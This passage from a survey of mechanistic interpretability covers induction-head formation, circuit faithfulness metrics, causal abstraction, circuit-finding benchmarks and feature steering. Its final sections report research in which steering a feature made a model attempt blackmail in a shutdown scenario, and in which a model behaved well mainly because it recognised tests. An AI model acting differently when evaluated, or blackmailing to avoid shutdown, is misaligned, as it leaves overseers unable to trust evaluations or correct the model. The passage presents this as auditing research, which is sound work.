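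The influence scores include only direct effects on the chosen head, although an example could help an induction head indirectly by improving the previous-token head it depends on. Scores for a single head can also mislead because heads can exchange roles in larger models. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, a head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger, so a history of that head alone would misrepresent what happened to the mechanism.

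The researchers also computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top examples had more abstract repetition, such as lists of months with numbers and search phrases built on one template. Retraining models of this size was too expensive, so nobody has checked whether these examples make the heads form sooner.

### Kinds of data that favour in-context learning

Changing the whole distribution of the training data gives clearer evidence about what kind of data matters. Chan, Santoro and colleagues did this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight images with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the model to label.

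A character's label normally stayed the same throughout training, so the model could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there instead. To test in-context learning, the researchers used new characters with randomly assigned labels, which the model couldn't have memorised.

Four changes to the data increased in-context learning:

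- a larger share of bursty sequences;
- more characters, each of which then appeared less often;
- several possible labels for each character, with one used consistently within a sequence;
- more variation between images of the same character.

The first two had to occur together. All of them make memorising less useful or harder compared with looking back. In most of these experiments, models that got better at in-context learning got worse at recalling memorised labels. Models did both well when trained on a skewed distribution in which a character's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common character appeared about half as often as the first. Word frequencies in many languages follow a similar pattern.

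Recurrent networks of similar size didn't learn in context from the same data, so the data aren't enough without a suitable architecture. But Chan and colleagues measured only behaviour and didn't examine which attention heads produced it.

### Why the change is sudden

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* connects the data to parts of the mechanism. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on a similar task and held chosen activations at ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. The model had to learn only the parts they hadn't clamped.

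Researchers identified three parts of the circuit: carrying information forward from the previous token, matching the current item with an earlier one, and copying the label to the output. When they clamped two of the parts, the model learned the third without the long plateau and sudden drop in loss otherwise seen. The sudden drop seems to occur because the model has to learn all three together.

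A product of three numbers behaves in the same way. Suppose a model has to make abc equal to 1 and has the loss ½(1 − abc)². The speed at which gradient descent raises a is proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Each part improves little until the others work, so progress is slow at first and then accelerates. This acceleration does not require a special training example.

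Using more classes of image delayed only the matching part of the induction head, and using more labels delayed only the copying part. Either change delayed the complete head, so measuring only the complete head would not have shown which part caused the delay.

The same experiments help explain why it can be misleading to ask which training data caused a particular head to form. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and removing the strongest one lowered the model's accuracy by only about 1 percentage point. When the researchers trained the model with only one of the eight heads available, it learned the task whichever head they chose, though at different speeds. The data made an induction head useful, and the random starting weights probably helped determine which head became one first.

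### Syntax in BERT

Attention to grammar also appears suddenly in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may attend from "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurately such attention patterns recovered the grammatical links between words. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and accuracy jumped around the start of that drop. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

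To test whether the attention pattern was necessary, the researchers added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative one encourages it. When λ was positive throughout training, the later jump in grammatical ability didn't happen. Encouraging the attention improved the model early on but made it worse later. Discouraging it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a slightly better model at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

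These results suggest that the early pattern helps BERT learn grammar but competes with other useful ways of predicting words. This conclusion is tentative because the penalty could also have interfered with other uses of the same attention, and because the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with grammatical ability among ordinary models with different random starts. The results concern the pattern's effects and don't identify the training text that produced it.

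### Susceptibilities

The susceptibility method asks how a component would respond if the mixture of data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, mix a small share h of new data, q′, into the original distribution, q:

q(h) = (1 − h)q + hq′

They imagine many slightly altered versions of a head's weights, with versions that have a lower loss being more likely. Let φ be the rise in the overall loss caused by altering the head, and ΔL the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ changes with h, up to a constant factor, and it equals

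χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance over the altered versions. No retraining is necessary, because noisy gradient steps from the trained weights can generate the versions.

The new data can be a single token in its context. Suppose three equally likely versions of a head raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and raise the loss on this token by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 more than they raise the overall loss. The covariance between these two sets of numbers is 0.02, so χ is −0.02. Damaging the head makes the token harder to predict, which suggests that the head helps predict it. A χ above the head's average over all tokens suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

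Baker and colleagues computed these values for every head in a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, then looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern distinguished the beginnings of words from their ends and was similar in all heads. The second separated the known induction circuit from the other heads in all four copies of the model, each trained from a different random start. This pattern accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second layer, so the researchers might have struggled to recognise it if earlier work hadn't already identified the circuit.

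This method is closely related to influence functions. Replacing φ with the loss on a test example turns the same covariance into a Bayesian influence function, which needs no inverse Hessian. Its accuracy depends on the sampling, and Baker and colleagues say the sampling settings are poorly understood. Each component also needs its own set of samples. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the analysis to 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and reports clusters for hundreds of patterns, from sentence openings to mathematical notation.

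A susceptibility describes how a trained component, near its current weights, responds to data. An induction head might respond strongly to LaTeX today even if it first formed on repeated names in news stories. To learn which data formed the head, researchers would have to change the data used before it appeared and retrain the model.

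## How can one tell whether a circuit is the model's real mechanism?

Retraining can test claims about how a head formed, but to test claims about what a trained model does, researchers change its activations and check whether the output changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct. Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of validation as the third step of reverse engineering, after dividing the network into parts and describing each part. Matching the model's output is not enough, because a cross-layer transcoder reproduced a toy network's output perfectly while skipping a step that the network needs.

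### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 Small by three criteria. A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model when researchers ablate everything outside it. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either can copy the right name on its own. The logit difference is 3 if at least one of them is working and 0 if neither is. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, because it reaches 3. But removing A from both the circuit and the full model shows that the circuit is incomplete, because the circuit drops to 0 while the model, which still has B, stays at 3.

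A circuit with both heads is complete, but removing only A from it changes nothing. The test for minimality therefore checks whether a node matters after other nodes have been removed. With B gone, removing A lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to establish, because the circuit's logit difference should stay close to the full model's whichever set of the circuit's nodes we remove from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets. Researchers can only search for the sets that produce the largest gap between the two, and Wang and colleagues' circuit failed this test.

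### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually express faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that the circuit recovers:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(ablated))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the logit difference, and "ablated" means the model with every node ablated. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the ablated model and 3.5 for the circuit, the score is 3.0/3.5, or 0.86. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract the ablated value. By that ratio, this circuit would score 0.88, and the ablated model would still score 0.13.

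The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.15 scores −0.1, and one with 4.7 scores 1.2. Scores above 1 can occur when a circuit leaves out heads that lower the logit of the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. If the aim is to explain the model, the target is 1, so a score of 1.2 is as far off as 0.8.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore uses two measures. Both are calculated from the scores of a series of circuits that range in size from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The performance ratio is the average score across circuit sizes. Higher is better, and it suits researchers looking for the parts that help the model do a task. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between each score and 1, so 0 is best. It suits researchers who want a circuit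 that reproduces everything the model does, including its mistakes.

### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated the model in exactly the same way. Some studies replaced whole nodes, while others replaced only the connections between nodes. The studies also differed in the replacement values they used and in whether they ablated every token position.

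To see how much the ablation method affects the score, the researchers retested the name-choosing circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated heads at particular positions, replacing their activations with averages over sentences with three different names. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from a single sentence instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matched the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

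A circuit's score can even depend on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the logit difference on one prompt is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit, and on another it is 1 for the full model and 2 for the circuit. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they averaged the ratios.

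An average can also hide large differences between prompts. The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this large when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

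The disagreement is partly about what the circuit should explain. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next.

The same problem arises even when researchers know exactly how a network works. Tracr turns a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. One such transformer outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". It uses one of its connections only for the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but copying its value from another input changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit, so three automatic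 search methods, including their own ACDC, appeared to fail because they left it out. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation both to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and all three methods found it perfectly.

A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the ablation. Seth and colleagues built their software library to report six diagnostics for a circuit instead of one score.

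### One circuit from two tasks

Most methods for finding circuits average each connection's importance over a set of prompts and return a single circuit. This assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests what happens when the model handles them differently.

They combined prompts from two unrelated tasks in equal numbers. One was addition, and the other was entity binding, where a model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured its faithfulness on each task separately:

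| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding each fail on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both tasks, and a researcher couldn't tell from its scores that it combines two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

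This can happen because importance is averaged across tasks. A connection with an importance of 4 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 2, so it ranks above a connection with an importance of 1 on both. The mixed circuit even beat the dedicated one on entity binding, so the dedicated search must have left out connections that would have helped.

A model might use several mechanisms even for prompts from a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

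The seven pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only partly overlap. But some of the losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

Rai and colleagues propose scoring how much each connection matters on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses, since prompts with similar scores don't necessarily share a mechanism.

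### Many circuits for one mechanism

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two circuits work differently because their connections differ. Makou and colleagues checked for this with their 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models. They had sorted tokens into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data and added a control set sampled in proportion to frequency. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of the five sets. Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, which could suggest that the models copy these tokens with a special mechanism.

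Testing every circuit on every band gave no reliable evidence for this. The researchers then copied activations from runs on one band into runs on another, and the activations proved interchangeable. Results were similar for subject-verb agreement, where a model chooses between forms such as "is" and "are".

A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the procedure correctly found different circuits, and the circuits didn't substitute for each other. The procedure could still have missed very small effects in Pythia, or differences inside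 a head that it treated as a single node.

These tests must keep only the connections in the proposed circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each node in the circuit. If a circuit uses one of a head's 100 outgoing connections, these studies also keep the other 99. Makou and colleagues found that keeping the extra connections could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, enough to hide both a missing mechanism and a difference between circuits.

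This study and the one by Rai and colleagues reach different conclusions about their tasks, but both show that comparing lists of connections isn't enough to tell whether two circuits express the same mechanism. They probably do if each circuit works on the other's prompts, even if they share few connections. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to detect whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either of them.

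### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests where a computation happens. It doesn't test a hypothesis about what each node computes, because a researcher could mislabel every node in a circuit without changing the faithfulness score. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests that hypothesis too. It replaces each node's activation with the value that node takes on another input, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. In that case, the model should perform as before.

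Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and we think that node P holds x + y, node Q holds z, and node R is irrelevant. To scrub a run on 1, 2 and 3, we give each node a value from a different run:

| Node | Proposed role | Replacement comes from | Why this input is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x + y | 3, 0, 8 | x + y is still 3 |
| Q | z | 7, 5, 3 | z is still 3 |
| R | None | 2, 9, 4 | Any input is allowed |

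The network should still output 6. Now suppose that P actually holds only x and R holds y. On the original input, the network still outputs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. After scrubbing, P supplies 3, R supplies 9 and Q supplies 3, so the output is 15 and we reject the hypothesis.

The full procedure also works backwards through the network. An early node may feed two later nodes that need replacements from different inputs, so the researcher has to treat every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full procedure impractical. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, and a path can pass through or bypass each one. That gives 2²⁴ paths, or nearly 17 million, before we distinguish between heads.

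Causal scrubbing can also fail to reject a hypothesis that claims too much. If we hypothesised that P stores x and y separately, we could replace P's value only with its value from another input with the same x and y. The hypothesis would pass even if P stored only their sum, because we never tried changing x and y while keeping the sum fixed.

### Matching an algorithm to the network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network behaves like a proposed algorithm when researchers change the same variable in both. They write down the algorithm, choose the part of the network that supposedly holds one of its variables, and copy the variable's value from one run into another. This step, called an interchange intervention, works like activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts exactly what the new answer should be.

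For three numbers, the algorithm might be

S = x + y, then answer = S + z

We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace S with its value on 4, 3 and 8, which is 7. The answer should become 7 + 3 = 10. We then copy the supposed location of S from the network's run on 4, 3 and 8 into its run on 1, 2 and 3. The result depends on what that part of the network really holds:

| What the copied part holds | Network's answer |
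|---|---|
| x + y | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| y + z | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The complete sum | 15 |
| Nothing that matters | 6 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. The choice of pairs matters. If we copied from a run on 4, 5 and 6 instead, the network would output 12 whether the node held x + y (9 + 3) or y + z (1 + 11). We couldn't learn which sum the node held from any number of pairs for which both possibilities predict the same output.

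A variable may be spread over many neurons instead of having a node to itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a variable by rotating the activations and swapping only a few of the rotated coordinates. It adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

Mueller and colleagues used this test to study how models answer multiple-choice questions. Their proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. If the right option is fourth in question A and second in question B, copying the position from B into A should make the model answer A with the second option's letter. With DAS, this worked for 91% to 100% of pairs in the best layer of each of three models.

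The same group tested whether models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. For 17 + 25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. For 30 + 47, it is 0. Copying the second carry into the first sum should change the answer from 42 to 32. Even in the best layer, DAS got the predicted answer only 65% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, which was no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable. The models might instead represent the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

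### Several algorithms in one network

An explanation that passes a test may not be the only one that would. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough that they could try every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

One study found several circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. It also tested two candidate algorithms using interchange interventions, which supported both perfectly. Each algorithm fitted in more than one place in the network.

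It is easy to see how a neuron can have two correct interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count both 1 and 2 as "true", the neuron computes "a or b". If we count only 2 as "true", it computes "a and b". There are likewise at least two ways to compute XOR:

(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a)

Both give the right output on every input, so only the intermediate values could distinguish them, and we partly choose how to interpret those values.

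XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests had few chances to rule out a candidate, and a richer task might eliminate more of them. But a larger network also contains many more possible circuits and interpretations. Researchers can't test them all, so they rarely know whether a different explanation would have passed too.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this is a problem. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model could accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same answer. Accepting any reliable explanation is reasonable if the model will only face inputs like the ones in the test. However, two explanations that make the same predictions for those inputs may make different predictions about new inputs or the effects of editing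 the model, and researchers can best test the explanations where their predictions differ.

### Dormant pathways

Swapping a direction instead of a whole node can produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda drew attention to this in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

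y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it only through h₃. The first neuron also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Now swap only the direction that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight, copying from a run where x is 5 into one where x is 1. Along this direction the two runs differ by 4 in h₁ + h₂, so the swap adds 2 to each neuron:

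| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run with x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| After the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output now matches that of the other run, but only because the swap activated h₂, a pathway the network never uses. The match therefore doesn't show that we have found where the network stores x. If we copy h₁ and h₂ completely, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1. Researchers should be suspicious when swapping a direction has a large effect but copying all the neurons that contain it has none.

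Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models, in the name-choosing task and in factual recall. Many such directions are possible in MLP layers. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer but only 768 dimensions in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output. DAS can combine one of these with a dormant direction, because its training only rewards swaps that produce the right answer.

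Wu and colleagues, including several developers of DAS, replied in January 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because explanations that seem correct can also meet it. Nearly any direction, even that of a single useful neuron, has some component that later weights ignore. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

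The reply weakens the case for rejecting a direction just because part of it has no effect, but the explanation of the three-neuron network is still wrong. Researchers can check for this problem by removing the ignored component and repeating the swap. In the example, that leaves only h₂, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. If a direction still works after this check, a dormant pathway is less likely to explain its effect.

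### When the mapping does the work

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map. A nonlinear map might find variables that the network represents in a way too complicated for a rotation to capture. But in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. Their maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name-choosing task in language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task.

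In the three-number example, a map could make the network appear to follow the algorithm even if the network never computes x + y. Suppose the activations are different for every input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work out x, y and z from them. The map can then compute x + y, replace the result, 3, with 7, and look up the activations for an input that adds up to the desired 10, such as 7, 0 and 3. The network answers 10, as the algorithm predicts, but this shows only that the network can add the three numbers, because the map did the intermediate step.

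This became a practical question in a 2025 competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added nonlinear functions to DAS. In tests on Llama-3.1 8B using questions about cities, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for the city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. These figures are for the simpler of the team's two methods, and the more flexible one did about equally well.

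Arad and colleagues cite Sutter's result and say that researchers need more controls to show that such methods find variables the model uses. The simpler method scored 53% on the carried one, against 54% for ordinary DAS, so it can't match a network to just any variable. A useful control would be to train the same map on a network with random weights. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained network isn't evidence about what training produced.

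### Which methods find the right circuit?

The most direct way to test a discovery method is to run it on a network whose circuit is already known. Following an earlier benchmark called InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the name-choosing task using a circuit they had specified in advance. They then measured the probability that a method would score a connection inside this circuit higher than one outside it, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

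For ordinary models, where nobody knows the right circuit, they used the circuit-model distance. Here are results for some of the methods, with two versions of EAP-IG that average gradients over changes to the input or to each layer's activations:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B (lower is better) |
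|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with changes to the input did best on average across all tasks and both measures. Scoring whole nodes did badly, partly because adding a node to the circuit also adds all its connections, which makes the circuit large.

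The most surprising result is that exact patching, which measures the true effect of each connection, did worse than guessing on the known circuit. It is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer prompts, which may partly explain the result. It also measures connections one at a time, and those effects may not predict the effect of removing many together.

All these evaluations replaced activations with their values on a contrasting prompt. Circuits found with the same kind of replacement scored better than those found by replacing activations with averages, as expected from Miller and colleagues' results. The ranking might therefore change under a different ablation.

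The circuit-model distance also gives little weight to small circuits. It covers circuit sizes from almost none of the connections to all of them and weights each range by its width, so circuits with up to 5% of the connections determine only about 5% of the result. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 5% and everything from 10% upwards would still get a distance of about 0.07. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand need to look at the scores for small sizes separately.

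In the competition, three teams submitted eight new ways to find circuits. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. This gave the best performance ratios, including 2.43 on the name-choosing task in GPT-2 Small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team discarded connections that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others, and generally got the smallest distances. Most of these improvements were slight, such as from 0.03 to 0.02 in GPT-2 Small, where there was little room to improve. The third team's method, which scores whole paths, also reached a distance of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but got 0.57 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won and that the best one depends on the measure.

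The benchmark also compared how well different units locate a variable that researchers already have in mind. DAS usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the proposed algorithm. Comparing sparse autoencoder features with the ordinary coordinates of the activations is more informative, because the same procedure selected from both. On the city questions in Gemma-2 2B, features averaged 64%, 49% and 53% for continent, country and language, while coordinates averaged 66%, 53% and 54%. Features were generally no better on the other tasks either.

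## What can these explanations be used for?

An incomplete explanation can still be useful, so researchers also judge explanations by what they can do with them. They have used features and circuits to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, choose which features to steer, and investigate models before and after release. The value of each result depends on how it compares with simpler methods, such as collecting better data, changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

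### Removing an unwanted cue

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Pythia-70M's activations on short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could fit the labels using either profession or gender. It mostly learned gender, and on balanced data, where half of each profession were women, it got the profession right only about 62% of the time.

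The researchers used gradients to find the sparse autoencoder features that contributed most to the classifier's output. A person then read examples of text that activated each feature and marked the features that concerned gender instead of work. Setting the marked features to zero raised accuracy to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the same biased data, with those features still at zero, raised it to about 93%, matching the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of neurons gave an accuracy of only about 75%, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose the neurons.

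This is one of the clearest practical successes for learned features, but someone who already knows that gender is the problem could usually collect some biographies of male nurses instead. The method is most valuable when no such data exist. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) points out that a highly capable model may detect hints that it is in a training environment, and developers can't realistically remove every hint. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team worked on a version of this problem in which every training example contained the unwanted cue. Removing the unwanted directions from the gradients failed, but removing them from the activations during fine-tuning worked. The same approach could stop a model trained on narrow misbehaviour from misbehaving more widely.

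### Editing a fact

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. The 2022 study of factual recall that added noise to embeddings also proposed a way to edit facts, which treats an MLP weight matrix W as a table of keys and values. Let k be the neuron activations for "Eiffel Tower" and v the output that would make the model place it in Rome. A simplified version of the edit is

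W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. If k is (1, 2), an input at right angles to it, such as (2, −1), produces the same output as before the edit. The outputs for other inputs change to the extent that those inputs overlap with k, and the full method uses an edit chosen to limit these unwanted changes.

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption about location in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For many facts in the language model GPT-J, they found essentially no relation between the effect of restoring a layer and the success of an edit at that layer. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact, and knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They then tried several other definitions of editing. Tracing helped predict success under one, in which the edit had to make the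 model recall the original fact despite noise on the subject's name, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

A successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored, because every layer adds to the same residual stream and a change to one layer can outweigh what another contributes. Suppose layer 5 raises the logit of "Paris" by 3 relative to "Rome". An edit to layer 9 can lower it by 6, and the model will then answer "Rome" although layer 5 is unchanged. Anyone who only wants to edit a fact can try a few layers on sample facts without first tracing where the fact is stored.

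### Choosing a feature to steer

Steering changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Features with similar descriptions often have different effects when steered. In May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner at Anthropic described two features that were active on a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to green things and directly promoted words for green. Inhibiting the first left the answer at "Green", while inhibiting the second changed it to "Red".

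The later features that each one feeds explain the difference. The first feature mainly feeds features for colour codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. The second feeds features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature matters when the question asks for a code. Inhibiting it did change the model's answer for green from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

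To rank these connections, the researchers multiplied the fixed weight from one feature to the next, w, by a measure of how active the two are together:

strength = w × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is an average over text. The fraction is the earlier feature's typical activation when the later one is active. If the fraction is 0.1, a weight of 5 gives a strength of only 0.5. If the features are often active together and the fraction is 2, a weight of 1 gives a strength of 2.

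They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and a score of 1 means it always put it last. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
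|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, standard descriptions, which use only the strongest examples, would rank the right feature about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. This made them almost useless for this purpose. Using all the information, including the connections, would improve the average rank only modestly, to about 2.1. The test used only a few groups, which were chosen to be difficult. With four candidates and one prompt, it is easier to steer each feature and see what happens. Predictions would save effort only when there are thousands of candidates or when testing the behaviour takes a lot of resources.

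The researchers also applied the method to a blackmail scenario, in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, only one fed into features for acting on desperation, while the others fed into features for discussing it. Strengthening that one feature made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening the others had no effect. Knowing this helps auditors decide which feature to monitor, although the experiment doesn't show that the feature would cause blackmail at its natural strength.

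### Audits before release

Interpretability is useful in audits, where a model's behaviour alone can be misleading. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them.

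Anthropic's interpretability team responded with a steering vector. In its simplest form, this is the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, here one that suggests a test and one that doesn't. The researchers subtract a multiple of the vector, v, from the residual stream, h:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. With this change, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. The internal evidence therefore changed the conclusion of the audit, because 0% could no longer count as a measure of how the model would behave when it didn't recognise a test. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. A full mechanism wasn't necessary either.

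The 8% could still include side effects of the intervention, because subtracting a vector might damage the model in a way that makes it misbehave whether or not it recognises the test. Some vectors removed every written mention of being tested without making the model blackmail anyone, so removing those mentions isn't enough to show that an intervention has worked. Comparing the vector with random ones of the same length would help rule out general damage.

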